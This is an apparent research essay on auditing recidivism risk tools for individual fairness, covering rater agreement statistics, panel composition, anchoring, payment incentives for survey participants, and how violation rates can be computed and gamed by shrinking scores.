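P is the chance that two randomly chosen raters give the same answer about a randomly chosen item. Pₑ is the chance that they would agree if every rater answered at random, using each answer as often as the panel did overall. The statistic is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Consider three raters who say whether the two defendants in each of four pairs are similar.

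| Pair | "Similar" | "Not similar" | Share of rater pairs that agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |

Three raters form three pairs on each case, and 8 of the 12 pairs agree, so P is 8/12, or 0.67. Half of all the answers are "similar", so Pₑ is 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.67 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.33, which means the raters' agreement is only a third of the way from chance to full agreement.

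In Shah's survey on similarity, kappa was 0.549 for pairs of Black defendants and 0.512 for pairs of white defendants. In the survey on acceptable score gaps, it was 0.40 among Black respondents and 0.43 among white respondents. Black respondents accepted 42% of the gaps and white respondents accepted 50%, so the agreement expected by chance (Pₑ) was about 0.51 and 0.50, respectively. From kappa and Pₑ, we can calculate that two members of the same panel gave the same answer about 71% of the time.

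Kappa also depends on how evenly the panel uses the two answers. If two raters agree 85% of the time and half of all answers are "similar", kappa is 0.70. If 90% of all answers are "similar", chance agreement rises from 50% to 82%, and the same 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. A survey of randomly chosen defendants, most of whom are nothing like each other, could therefore have a low kappa even if people seldom disagreed.

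### Noise and values can give the same kappa

The two invented panels below both answer "similar" half the time. In the first, everyone has the same view of every pair but often makes careless errors. In the second, nobody makes such errors, but two groups of equal size disagree about 60% of the pairs.

| | One view, many slips | Two camps, no slips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a rater departs from his or her usual answer | 18% | 0% |
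| Two raters agree | 70% | 70% |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A rater gives the same answer when asked again | 70% | 100% |

Repeated items can distinguish the two panels, which kappa can't do. This matters because the panels should be handled differently. In the first, a majority vote among many people would recover the shared view. In the second, a majority vote on the disputed pairs would depend on which camp happened to have one more member, and adding people would not settle the disagreement.

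Existing results allow a rough version of this comparison for predictions of crime. Tan and colleagues found that on average 80% of a group of 20 gave the same answer about a defendant, which means that two members of a group agreed at least 66% of the time. When Mallari and colleagues' participants judged a profile a second time, they repeated their first answer about 75% of the time. If everyone had the same views and only made occasional mistakes, people would agree with each other as often as they agree with themselves. The difference is at most nine points, so most of the disagreement about who will reoffend could be noise. However, the figures come from different experiments, and some answers may have changed because the race shown with the profile changed.

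Shah's results suggest that some disagreement about fairness comes from real differences in the score gaps people will accept. For the middle half of white respondents, the largest acceptable gap ranged from 0.035 to 0.178. Two people at opposite ends of that range would disagree about every gap in between, even if both answered carefully.

Carelessness can also look like a strict standard in these data. Shah's stricter measure of tolerance, which requires 90% acceptance, starts from the smallest gaps. Someone clicking at random accepts about half of them, so they nearly always fail at the start, and the procedure records the smallest gap they saw as their tolerance. The measure based on a fitted curve gives a tolerance even to people who accepted large gaps more often than small ones. These people were probably confused or not reading, so counting them would have been a simple test of carelessness.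 Shah describes no attention checks or repeated pairs in either survey. A few random clickers should have little effect on the medians, but more on the spread between respondents.

### Who is on the panel

If some disagreement reflects values, the result depends on whom researchers ask. In *Whose Preferences?*, Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) studied this by asking 1,000 people, half from Mechanical Turk and half from Prolific, about the moderation of online comments. Participants saw two similar, often offensive, comments about different groups, such as two religions, and said whether it would be unfair to delete one and keep the other. Each person judged 20 pairs, whereas in an earlier dataset people could judge as many as they liked, so a few very active workers could have supplied most of the answers.

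The researchers then estimated how each characteristic of a participant affected the odds of accepting different treatment, holding the others constant. The last column shows how the odds ratio would change a 50% chance.

| Participant | Compared with | Odds ratio | 50% becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No high school diploma | Bachelor's degree | 0.56 | 36% |
| High school only | Bachelor's degree | 0.79 | 44% |
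| Political independent | Democrat | 0.81 | 45% |
| Aged 38 or over | Under 38 | 0.85 | 46% |
| White | Not white | 0.94 | 48% |
| Male | Female | 1.01 | 50% |

The differences by race and sex could easily be due to chance, while the others were statistically significant. The paper's text reverses the direction of the age difference shown in its table. People with less education were more likely to insist on equal treatment. If the same holds for defendants, it is a problem for studies with mostly educated participants, such as those by Fogliato and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues.

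Still, most of these effects are small. When Agis Lerner and colleagues also trained models to predict people's answers, a model trained on one group's answers usually predicted that group no better than models trained on other groups' answers. All the models did better for some groups than for others, including people aged 38 and over. Matching a panel to the population is therefore worth doing, but it doesn't guarantee that the panel includes every common view, because people who share a background still disagree.

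### Combining answers without erasing a minority

Researchers need to combine many answers into one standard. Majority voting, which Shah used for similarity, removes random slips well but does not show how close each vote was. Averaging the answers keeps that information.

For numerical answers such as tolerances, a few extreme people can't move the median far, but half the panel wants something stricter than the median. Among Shah's Black respondents, the median tolerance was 0.035 on the 90% measure, and a quarter of respondents were below 0.020. A rule that three quarters of them could accept would have to use 0.020. The choice between the two figures depends on how much weight to give people who object, and no statistical method can determine that.

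Agis Lerner and colleagues gave demographic groups equal weight by training a separate model on each group's answers and averaging the models' predictions. A large group therefore could not outvote a small one just by supplying more answers. The averaged models predicted the judgements of people who belonged to particular combinations of groups better than a single model trained on everyone's answers did.

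Other methods try to correct each person's ratings before combining them, because some people use only the middle of a scale and others use all of it. If Ann rates three defendants 2, 3 and 4 and Ben rates them 1, 3 and 5, subtracting each person's average and dividing by the spread of their ratings makes the two sets identical. This correction is right if Ben just uses the scale more freely. If he really thinks the defendants differ more than Ann does, it removes a disagreement that the auditor wanted to know about.

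A related approach gives more weight to reliable raters. When people's mistakes are independent, the most accurate way to combine yes-or-no answers gives each person a weight of

log(a / (1 − a)),

where a is the probability that the person is right. Someone who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94 and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first person outweighs seven of the second.

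Telling careless answers from real disagreement is difficult without a standard to check them against. Researchers can compare predictions with rearrests, but this favours raters who have picked up the pattern of policing. Questions about fairness have no correct answers to compare with, so a method has to judge raters by how often they agree with everyone else. If three of ten raters discount arrest records because they think police patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will often disagree with the other seven, and the method will rate them as unreliable and give their answers almost no weight. This works well for correcting one rater's odd habits, but it strengthens any bias that most of the panel share.

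Removing a bias that panel members share requires information beyond their ordinary answers. Researchers could show the same profile with different races, as Mallari and colleagues did, measure how much the answers change, and subtract that change. But the change in that experiment was about one percentage point, so subtracting it would leave nearly all of the racial gap.

### Does seeing the tool's score first change the answer?

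People who know a tool's score may agree with each other because they all moved towards it. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Fogliato and colleagues tested for it with their 531 participants. Everyone first judged 14 people without the tool. For the next 25, about half the participants saw the tool's estimate with the vignette. The others answered first, then saw the estimate and could revise their answer.

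| When participants gave their estimate | Average distance from the tool's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Before seeing the tool's | 18.8 points |
| With the tool's on screen from the start | 16.1 points |
| When revising, after seeing the tool's | 13.3 points |

People who revised an earlier answer ended up closer to the tool's estimate than people who saw it from the start, which is the opposite of what anchoring would predict. Accuracy was about 57% in both groups. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that participants did not anchor on the tool. They suggest that writing down an answer first may have made people more aware of the tool's influence. People may also have taken the chance to revise as an invitation to do so.

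This result compares two ways of showing people a tool's estimate, so it doesn't show that the estimate has no effect. Answers given with the estimate on screen were 2.7 points closer to it than answers given without it, and people who revised their answers moved 37% of the way towards it on average. Yes-or-no predictions changed less. They matched the tool's predictions 61.7% of the time before people saw its estimate and 65.4% afterwards. Fogliato and colleagues also looked for but did not find the effect that Green and Chen had found, in which a tool's predictions raised people's estimates more for black defendants.

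Even answers that people give before seeing a defendant's score may not be fully independent if the survey shows the tool's estimate after each answer. By the thirtieth vignette, Fogliato and colleagues' participants had seen the tool's estimates for 15 other people and could have learned roughly how it works. They gave their first 14 answers before seeing any estimates, but learned after each one whether the person had been rearrested, so each part of the experiment exposed them to at least one of these influences.

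Asking people which score gaps are acceptable requires showing them scores. Shah used scores from a simple regression rather than COMPAS, but the two models rely on some of the same facts and will often rank defendants alike. Assigning invented scores at random would be safer. People might still anchor on them, but this could not bias their answers in favour of the tool under audit, because the scores would have no connection with it.

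## How should participants be paid?

Payment can sway participants' answers, as can a score shown on the screen. Most studies pay a fixed amount for finishing the survey, and many add a bonus. The bonus can reward effort, such as giving written reasons; accuracy, meaning answers that match what later happened to the defendant; or agreement with other participants.

Researchers seldom discuss how they choose to pay participants. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with help from AI. Of these, 52 mentioned a bonus, but only 12 considered how payment might have affected the results. Researchers mostly set the amounts by rule of thumb. Payment also varies widely across studies of lay judgements about defendants.

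| Study | Fixed pay | Bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dressel and Farid | $1 | $5 for being right about more than 65% of 50 defendants |
| Wang and colleagues | £8.50 | $0.10 gained or lost on each of 200 bail decisions |
| Green and Chen | $2 | Up to $2, by Brier score, for 25 probabilities |
| Lin and colleagues | $1 | Up to $5, by Brier score, for 50 probabilities |
| Nguyen and colleagues | $3.70 | Extra for answers in line with "common sense" and for written reasons |
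| Shah | $20 an hour | None mentioned |

### All or nothing at 65%

Dressel and Farid paid participants $1, or $6 if they beat 65% accuracy by getting at least 33 of 50 answers right, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, an online archive of problems with AI. Someone who is right 62% of the time, the average in the first wave, has about a one in three chance of getting that many. The chance is about 60% for someone with 67% accuracy and about 3% for someone who answers "no" every time. Participants therefore had a good reason to try, but their pay also depended heavily on luck, since a single answer could make a $5 difference.

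The bonus can also stop motivating participants before they finish. They can no longer earn it after an eighteenth mistake, and Dressel and Farid showed participants their running accuracy, so participants could tell when this had happened. At 62% accuracy, the eighteenth mistake comes at around the 47th vignette on average, so the problem mainly affects weak or unlucky participants.

Payment for accuracy can be hard to earn when the target is high. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants who predicted recidivism with AI assistance could earn $1 if they were right in more than 85% of 15 cases, which allowed at most two mistakes. Someone with 67% accuracy would have had about an 8% chance of earning the money.

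### Ten cents for each bail decision

Wang and colleagues avoided the threshold by paying for every answer. A participant gained $0.10 for each correct bail decision and lost $0.10 for each incorrect one. "Correct" meant granting bail to a defendant who had no new arrest within two years, or refusing it to one who did. For someone who is right with probability a, the expected bonus in dollars is

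200 × [0.10a − 0.10(1 − a)] = 40a − 20.

Wang and colleagues report 62.4% accuracy for the bail decisions, which would earn a participant $4.96. They drew their 200 defendants from Dressel and Farid's 1,000, where the base rate was 48%, so granting bail to everyone would have been right about 52% of the time and earned about $0.80. Reading the vignettes therefore earned a participant roughly $4 more for 71 minutes' work.

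Participants were asked whether the person should get bail, but the bonus scored their answers only as predictions of rearrest. Suppose a participant thinks a man has a 70% chance of being rearrested but should be released anyway because the charge is minor. Granting bail gains 10 cents with probability 0.3 and loses 10 cents with probability 0.7, for an average loss of 4 cents. Refusing bail earns 4 cents on average. Giving his or her real opinion therefore costs the participant an average of 8 cents. Over 50 such defendants, that adds up to $4, about as much as the participant could expect to gain by reading the vignettes at all.

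Some participants apparently accepted this, since the most lenient one granted bail to nearly everyone he or she considered likely to reoffend. Others may have refused bail they would have granted for a flat fee, and we can't tell from the answers who did which. Because the bonus rewarded everyone for the same cutoff, it probably made participants' views on bail look more alike than they were.

Oddly, participants earned no bonus for their risk ratings, although Wang and colleagues learned their distances from those ratings. Attaching the bonus to the ratings instead of the bail answers would have suited both questions better. A prediction can be compared with a recorded outcome, even if that record is imperfect, and participants could then have answered the bail question as they saw fit.

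### Why a Brier score rewards honest probabilities

A bonus for correct answers gives participants a reason only to be on the correct side of 50%. Suppose a participant believes that a defendant has a chance q of a new arrest, and a correct answer pays b. "Yes" then earns bq on average and "no" earns b(1 − q), so "yes" is the better answer whenever q is above 50%. Deducting money for mistakes, as Wang and colleagues did, increases the difference in pay between right and wrong answers but does not change the cutoff. Asking for a probability and paying whenever it falls on the correct side would not help either, because someone who believes 51% could write 99% and expect the same pay. This is a serious limitation for learning a distance, which depends on how far apart the ratings are.

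Green and Chen paid for probabilities in a way that removes this freedom. For each defendant, a participant who gave probability p received

$0.08 × [1 − (p − y)²],

where y is 1 if the defendant was rearrested or missed a court date, and 0 otherwise. The part in square brackets is one minus the squared error that the Brier score averages. If the participant's real belief is q, the expected value of that part is

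q[1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − q)[1 − p²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

The participant controls only the last term. It is zero when p equals q, and any other report lowers the expected payment. Someone who believes the probability is 70% can expect 6.32 cents for reporting 70%, 6 cents for 50% and 5.6 cents for 100%.

The derivation assumes that participants care only about their average earnings. A report of 50% pays 6 cents whatever happens, so someone who dislikes risk might report a number closer to 50% than they believe. The derivation also assumes that participants know honesty pays best. Green and Chen explained the payment in a tutorial and included it in a test that participants had to pass before starting.

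But the differences in pay are tiny. Answering 50% for all 25 defendants would have earned $1.50, and the average participant earned $1.54. If the defendants in the experiment broke the terms of their release at the overall rate of 29.8%, someone who knew that rate could have earned about $1.58 by answering 30% every time without reading anything. Participants rated the task fairly enjoyable, at 3.6 out of 5, which may have held their attention more than the chance to earn a few more cents.

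The bonus in Lin and colleagues' study gave participants a reason to report what they believed, but it could not correct their tendency to overestimate the risk of arrest for violence. Only 11% of the defendants had such an arrest, so a participant who answered 12% for every defendant would have had an average score of 0.90 out of 1. If the bonus was proportional to the score, that participant would have earned about $4.50 of the possible $5.

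### Putting a price on each kind of mistake

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) tested several bonuses for participants. They recruited people on Prolific who had reported jury service in their profiles. Everyone judged the same 50 Broward defendants, 24 of whom had a new arrest. For each defendant, participants made a yes-or-no prediction, saw the prediction of a tool with 68% accuracy, and could then change their answer.

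In the first of three studies, 103 people did this for a flat £2. In the third, 100 other people received £2 plus one of five bonuses, with 20 people per bonus. Three of the bonuses paid 20p for a correct prediction and differed in how much they deducted for a mistake. The other two paid 10p for agreeing with the tool, whether or not it was right. In the weak version of these, disagreeing with the tool gained 50p if correct and lost 20p if wrong. In the strong version, it gained 20p if correct and lost 50p if wrong. A negative total counted as zero. The table shows the results for the final answers.

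| Bonus | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (first study) | 61.6% | 34.8% | 42.3% |
| Lose 20p for any mistake | 59.6% | 40.3% | 40.4% |
| Lose 50p for a false positive, 10p for a false negative | 61.1% | 30.2% | 48.3% |
| Lose 10p for a false positive, 50p for a false negative | 58.4% | 49.0% | 33.5% |
| Agree with the tool, weak | 61.3% | 38.5% | 38.9% |
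| Agree with the tool, strong | 64.5% | 29.6% | 41.8% |

The even-handed accuracy bonus had almost no effect on predictions. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people already wanted to answer correctly. The lopsided bonuses did change predictions, even before participants saw the tool's advice. Participants who stood to lose more from false positives predicted a new crime 6.8 percentage points less often than participants on flat pay (p = .03), and those who stood to lose more from false negatives did so 10.9 points more often (p = .001). Neither group became more accurate, but the kinds of mistakes they made changed.

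Participants changed their answers in the right direction, but by much less than the bonuses justified. If q is the chance of a new arrest and a false positive loses 50p, "yes" earns 20q − 50(1 − q) pence on average and "no" earns 20(1 − q) − 10q, so "yes" earns more only when q is above 70%. With the penalties swapped, the threshold is 30%. Under the first scheme, answering "no" for all 50 defendants would have earned £2.80, while the error rates in the table imply that participants averaged about £1. Under the second, answering "yes" every time would have earned £2.20, compared with an average of about 55p.

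Bonuses for agreeing with the tool also led participants to change more of their predictions after seeing its advice. People on flat pay changed 7.6% of their predictions, and the two bonuses raised this by 6.2 and 7.9 percentage points. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues take this as evidence that paying people to follow advice works, although their measure counts changes away from the advice as well as towards it. The weaker bonus also gave participants less reason to follow the tool than the plain accuracy bonus did. Under the weaker bonus, disagreeing paid better whenever a participant thought the tool had more than a 43% chance of being wrong, compared with 50% under the accuracy bonus. Participants may have reacted to being paid for agreement at all, without working out when agreeing would pay more.

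All of these figures are rough because each bonus group had only 20 people. The comparison group also came from the earlier study, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to flat pay or a bonus. The effect of the false positive penalty in particular could be partly chance. The shift between false negatives and false positives is still what one would expect, and it is awkward for fairness research. How much worse it is to detain a harmless person than to release a dangerous one is a moral question, and a researcher who sets the penalties, even equal ones, answers it for the participants.

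### Questions without an answer key

Court records show who was arrested again, but not whether two defendants deserved the same treatment or how large a score gap was acceptable. A researcher who wants to pay a bonus for accuracy therefore has to base it on rearrests, which rewards participants for reproducing the effects of heavier policing. Without the bonus, participants have less financial reason to think carefully.

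Researchers who pay a flat rate accept that risk. Shah paid participants $20 an hour for judgements of similarity and of acceptable score gaps, whatever their answers. At that rate, Wang and colleagues' 71-minute survey would cost about $24 per person. Studies of predictions can also pay by the hour. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) paid £11.54 an hour. But if researchers set a fixed fee based on the expected time, someone who clicks through in half that time earns twice the intended hourly wage.

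The first and third studies by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that flat pay does little harm to predictions, at least among people who pass attention checks. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that performance pay improves answers on tasks where extra effort helps. Predicting rearrest from seven facts may not be such a task, because participants have so little to study. Comparing two defendants takes more reading, so carelessness might do more harm there, and researchers could not detect it by measuring accuracy.

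Asking participants to explain their answers can make careful work more likely without favouring a particular answer. Agis Lerner and colleagues paid a flat $2.40 for a survey that took a median of 13 minutes. They checked by hand any submission whose written explanation seemed incoherent, and discarded those they judged inadequate. Nguyen and colleagues made explanations optional and paid extra for them. Either approach rewards someone who calls a pair unfair as much as someone who calls it fair. However, participants can have a chatbot write the explanation, which weakens both approaches.

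### Paying for agreement

Nguyen and colleagues offered a second bonus to encourage participants to "align their fairness evaluation with common sense." They report neither the amount nor how they decided what counted as common sense. Participants who heard about this bonus had a reason to give the answer they expected most people to consider sensible. This could have affected the findings on race, because participants who mentioned race mostly wrote that it should not matter. They may have believed this, but it was also the safest guess at what a researcher would call common sense.

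A simple bonus for matching another participant has the same flaw. Suppose Ana thinks two defendants deserve the same treatment and expects 40% of people to agree with her. If she is right, her honest answer would match a randomly chosen participant's 40% of the time and the opposite answer would match 60% of the time, so she would earn more by hiding her view.

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005 in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, is designed to remove this penalty. It relies on people's tendency to treat their own view as a clue to what others think. Suppose people who favour equal treatment for the pair expect 40% of others to agree, while people who oppose it expect only 20% of others to favour it. The researcher converts each answer into the matching forecast, 40% or 20%, and pays according to that forecast's Brier score against another participant's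 answer. By the formula above, people on both sides can expect to earn more by answering honestly. Ana, who is in the minority, can expect 0.76 for her honest answer and 0.72 for the opposite one, while someone who opposes equal treatment can expect 0.84 and 0.80 respectively.

This version requires the researcher to know the 40% and the 20% in advance, and everyone on each side to share the same expectation. These conditions are hard to meet for a pair of defendants nobody has judged before. Honesty also maximises a participant's expected payment only if the others are honest. If all participants always oppose equal treatment, each forecast of 20% is scored against an outcome of zero and earns 0.96, more than anyone can expect for telling the truth. The researcher then gets no information from their answers.

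In *Trick or Treat*, a 2014 experiment by Gao, Mao and colleagues, online participants played a repeated game in which they reported private information. When they received peer prediction payments, which depend on other players' reports, they tended to coordinate on uninformative reports. When the payments did not depend on other players' reports, most people told the truth consistently. Participants in a survey about defendants would find it harder to coordinate because they don't play repeated rounds together, but workers on crowdsourcing platforms do exchange tips.

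The Bayesian truth serum, from Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), does not require the researcher to know people's expectations. Participants give their own answer and also estimate what share of people will give each answer. Apart from a separate reward for good estimates, an answer earns

log(actual share / average estimated share),

where the average is a geometric mean. If 30% of participants favour equal treatment but the average estimate was 20%, that answer earns log(30/20), or 0.41. The opposite answer, with an actual share of 70% and an average estimate of 80%, earns −0.13. The reward goes to answers that are more common than people predicted, so a minority view can win. Because people who hold a view tend to give higher estimates of how common it is, each can expect other people to underestimate it, and so expects an honest answer to score well.

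Prelec's proof assumes a large number of participants who start with the same expectations about the population, learn from their own opinion in the same way, and believe that the others are answering honestly. The assumption of shared expectations is especially doubtful for fairness questions, because someone from a heavily policed neighbourhood and someone from a quiet suburb may start with very different ideas of what the public thinks about arrest records. Few participants could check the formula, so they mostly have to take the researcher's word that honest answers will earn them more.

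The best-known test on a morally sensitive subject is a 2012 survey by John, Loewenstein and Prelec, *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*. More than 2,000 psychologists answered questions about their own research conduct. Some learned that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful this scoring method rated their answers. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% in the comparison group. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, since few people would falsely confess. But those psychologists knew the answer and had a reason to hide it, whereas someone judging two strangers usually has less to hide and may not have formed an opinion yet.

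In an experiment reported in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011), Shaw, Horton and Chen compared social and financial incentives for crowd workers classifying a website's content. Workers did better when they had to think about how their peers would respond and their pay depended on it, while most other incentives had weak effects. The task had correct answers against which to measure improvement, but a question about fair treatment does not. Greater agreement under such a scheme could therefore come from closer reading or from better guesses about the majority.

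For fairness questions, flat pay with a small bonus for written reasons therefore seems the safest choice at present. Researchers who also need risk estimates can pay for those separately by Brier score. They should ask the fairness questions first and tell participants that no bonus depends on which answers they give to them. Otherwise, participants who have just been paid to predict arrests may keep doing so when asked what is fair.

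## How could an audit use the judgements?

Official validations compare a tool's scores with what people did after release. They don't test whether similar people get similar scores, but judgements from the public could help an audit do so.

### What official reviews measure

The latest official review of PATTERN, the risk assessment tool for federal prisons, is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). Its two outside consultants studied 40,293 people who left prison between October 2018 and September 2019. They counted any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years as recidivism, leaving out traffic offences other than impaired driving. These reviews are meant to be annual, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons lists none after August 2024. GAO nonetheless judged in January 2026 that the Justice Department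 had met the validation requirement.

The consultants tested accuracy, change over time and racial neutrality. PATTERN has four scales, which predict any recidivism and violent recidivism separately for men and women. Their AUCs ranged from 0.745 to 0.776 at the last assessment before release. Men who dropped to a lower risk level on the general scale during their sentence had a recidivism rate of 35.5%, compared with 47.4% for men whose level stayed the same.

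The results on race were worse. On PATTERN's general scale, black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same score, and Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. The general scale overstates black men's risk relative to white men's. The violence scale understates it, since black men were 4.9 points more likely to reoffend than white men with the same score. The National Institute of Justice calls these disparities its leading concern about the tool. Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025) ran the same three kinds of test in *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*. Labrecque and Hester were the consultants on the official review.

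Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, examined RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They assembled records of 17,542 releases and built new scoring models, which they judged by accuracy and by gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They defined recidivism as entering prison on a new sentence within five years. This is legally complicated to establish, so specialists in sentence enforcement checked samples of the labels until a program reproduced their decisions.

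Singh and Castillo also measured how often equally accurate models disagree about the same person. This is close to individual fairness, which instead compares one model's predictions for two people.

Neither the federal review nor the Catalan study includes lay judgements among its measures. PATTERN's scoring guide shows what they might add. On the general scale for men, a 40-year-old gets 21 points for age and a 41-year-old gets 14. If two men have otherwise identical records worth 20 points, the younger one scores 41, which is medium risk, and the older one scores 34, which is low. The low-risk man can earn up to five more days of credit towards release for every 30 days of programmes. Recidivism does fall with age, so the drop in points at 41 improves PATTERN's AUC. The official tests would not flag the difference between these two men's scores, but a panel of ordinary people might well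 judge the men to be alike.

### From judgements to a violation rate

An audit based on such a panel could have five steps:

1. Sample pairs of defendants from the tool's records.
2. Show each pair to several people, without the scores, and ask whether a risk tool should treat the two similarly.
3. Fix a tolerance, using answers from people who have judged which score gaps are acceptable.
4. Among the pairs judged similar, count those whose scores differ by more than the tolerance.
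5. Report that count as a share of the similar pairs, with its uncertainty.

Most randomly chosen pairs have very different records, so an auditor will probably want to include more pairs with similar records. That's fine as long as the auditor reports it, because the violation rate then describes those pairs and not the whole file. Choosing pairs by the size of their score gap is more dangerous. Shah did this in the survey on tolerance because respondents had to see both small and large gaps. Black respondents rejected 58% of the gaps in that survey, but that isn't a violation rate for the scoring model, because Shah chose how many large gaps to show them.

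The auditor should set the tolerance before looking at the tool's score gaps, because afterwards it is too easy to pick a number that makes the tool pass or fail. The tolerance also has to be on the same scale as the scores. PATTERN's general scale for men runs from −22 to 109, so the seven points between the 40-year-old and the 41-year-old are 0.053 of the range. But in the consultants' regressions, each extra point is associated with about 5% higher odds of recidivism, so seven points would raise a 50% chance to about 58%, a gap of 0.08. With a tolerance of 0.063, the median among Shah's white respondents, the pair passes on the point scale but fails on the probability scale. I expect probabilities are the better choice for most audits, since they are what Shah's respondents saw.

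A count of violations treats a gap just over the tolerance the same as a huge one. Shah uses a measure that reflects the size of the gaps. It finds the smallest adjustment to the scores that would remove every violation, where the size of an adjustment is the largest change to any one score. For a single pair with scores of 0.7 and 0.4 and a tolerance of 0.05, the answer is 0.125, which brings the scores to 0.575 and 0.525. The pair or chain of pairs that requires the largest movement determines this number. Because one careless judgement can therefore inflate it, the measure is useful alongside the count but a poor replacement for it.

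### How sure is the rate?

Suppose people judge 1,000 pairs similar, and in 220 of them the scores differ by more than the tolerance. The violation rate is 22%. If the pairs are independent, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78 / 1,000) = 0.026,

or 2.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from 19.4% to 24.6%.

Pairs that share a defendant are not independent, so 1,000 of them hold less information than 1,000 pairs with no defendants in common. Suppose a clerk's mistake gives one man a score that is far too high. If he appears in ten pairs, that mistake may add ten violations, none of which would appear in a sample without him.

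A rough correction multiplies the variance by

1 + kρ,

where k is the number of other pairs that share a defendant with a given pair, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two such pairs. With 200 defendants who each appear in ten pairs, there are still 1,000 pairs, but each one shares a defendant with 18 others. If ρ is 0.1, the variance is 2.8 times as large and the margin grows from 2.6 points to 4.3.

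The simplest solution is to use each defendant once. That takes 2,000 defendants for 1,000 pairs, and the Broward file has more than enough. If the tool's file has too few, the auditor can estimate the margin of error by repeatedly redrawing the defendants at random, with replacement, and recalculating the rate each time. Redrawing the pairs instead would give the misleading 2.6 points again. The auditor also needs to resample the raters, because another panel would have called somewhat different pairs similar.

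This kind of margin doesn't cover mistakes in the judgements themselves. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 "similar" pairs got that label only through careless clicks, and 60 of those have large score gaps, as one would expect of people who aren't alike. The other 900 pairs then contain 160 violations, a rate of 17.8%. That is below the first interval, and a bigger sample would not fix the error.

### A tool can pass by shrinking its scores

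A low violation rate can also be misleading even when all the judgements are sound. Shah trained small neural networks to predict recidivism in the Broward data, with a penalty for score gaps that were too large for the distance between two defendants. One version used a looser tolerance of 0.10 for both black and white defendants. Others used the medians from the tolerance survey, which were 0.039 for black defendants and 0.063 for white defendants, or used 0.039 for both groups. Shah then tested every model against the survey medians.

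Shah also tried something much cruder, which was to take the loosest model and pull all its scores towards 0.5:

new score = 0.5 + α × (old score − 0.5).

With α at 0.1, every gap shrinks to a tenth of its size.

| Model | Violations | Accuracy | Brier loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with 0.10 for both groups | 22.1% | 68.1% | 0.211 |
| Trained with 0.039 and 0.063 | 3.4% | 67.2% | 0.218 |
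| Trained with 0.039 for both groups | 1.9% | 66.6% | 0.222 |
| First model, gaps halved | 2.0% | 68.1% | 0.224 |
| First model, gaps cut to a tenth | 0.0% | 68.1% | 0.244 |

The model in the last row has no violations, yet it produces the same decisions as the model in the first row. For example, shrinking changes the scores of two similar defendants from 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.52 and 0.49. The gap falls from 0.3 to 0.03, which is within either tolerance. But if a court detains everyone above 0.5, it still detains the first defendant and releases the second.

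The Brier loss of 0.244 does reveal a problem, because answering 0.5 for everyone would give 0.250, so the scores have lost nearly all their value as probabilities. Milder shrinking is harder to spot. Halving the gaps leaves about as few violations as the strictest training does, with better accuracy and a Brier loss only 0.002 higher. An auditor who saw only these three columns might reasonably prefer the shrunken model, although its developer has done nothing to treat similar people more alike.

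The standard official measures would not detect this trick. Shrinking the scores keeps everyone in the same order, so the AUC stays the same. Each group's error rates also stay the same if the cutoff is 0.5 or moves with the scores. The federal consultants' test for race, which compares people with equal scores, would also give the same result.

So an auditor should publish at least two things alongside the violation rate. The first is the share of similar pairs who end up on opposite sides of the cutoff, since shrinking the scores can't lower it. This share is a blunt measure on its own, because it counts a pair with scores of 0.51 and 0.49 as a violation. The second is how well the scores work as probabilities, measured by the Brier loss and by comparing predicted with actual rearrest rates. The comparison would reveal the problem with the shrunken model, where a group with scores around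 0.53 might have a rearrest rate of 80%.

In Shah's results, training to the survey medians lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. That loss may be harmful, but an auditor can't simply read it as one more wrong decision per hundred people, because the outcome being predicted is rearrest. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that common models such as regressions add racial bias to what is already in the Broward data, so some of the lost accuracy may be accuracy at predicting biased arrests.

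The 22.1% also doesn't measure how unfair the first model is by the respondents' own standard, because Shah had altered the features behind the distances used to identify similar pairs. This doesn't affect the comparison between the rows, since shrinking would make a count misleading for any set of pairs.

### Pairs from different groups

Shah's rules apply only between defendants of the same race, so they don't limit the gap between racial groups. If a developer added 0.2 to every black defendant's score, and nobody reached the top of the scale, the violation rate would stay the same because the gaps within each group would not change. The audit would not compare a black and a white defendant with identical records, even though their scores, which used to be equal, would now differ by 0.2.

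PATTERN raises the same issue with sex, because it has different points and cutoffs for men and women. Being under 26 adds 35 points for a man and 30 for a woman on the general scales, and medium risk starts at 40 for men and 39 for women. An audit that paired men only with men, and women only with women, could find both scales consistent without showing how a man and a woman with the same history compare. There may be good reasons for the difference, since 47% of the men and 31% of the women in the federal review reoffended within three years, but an audit should still ask people whether it is fair.

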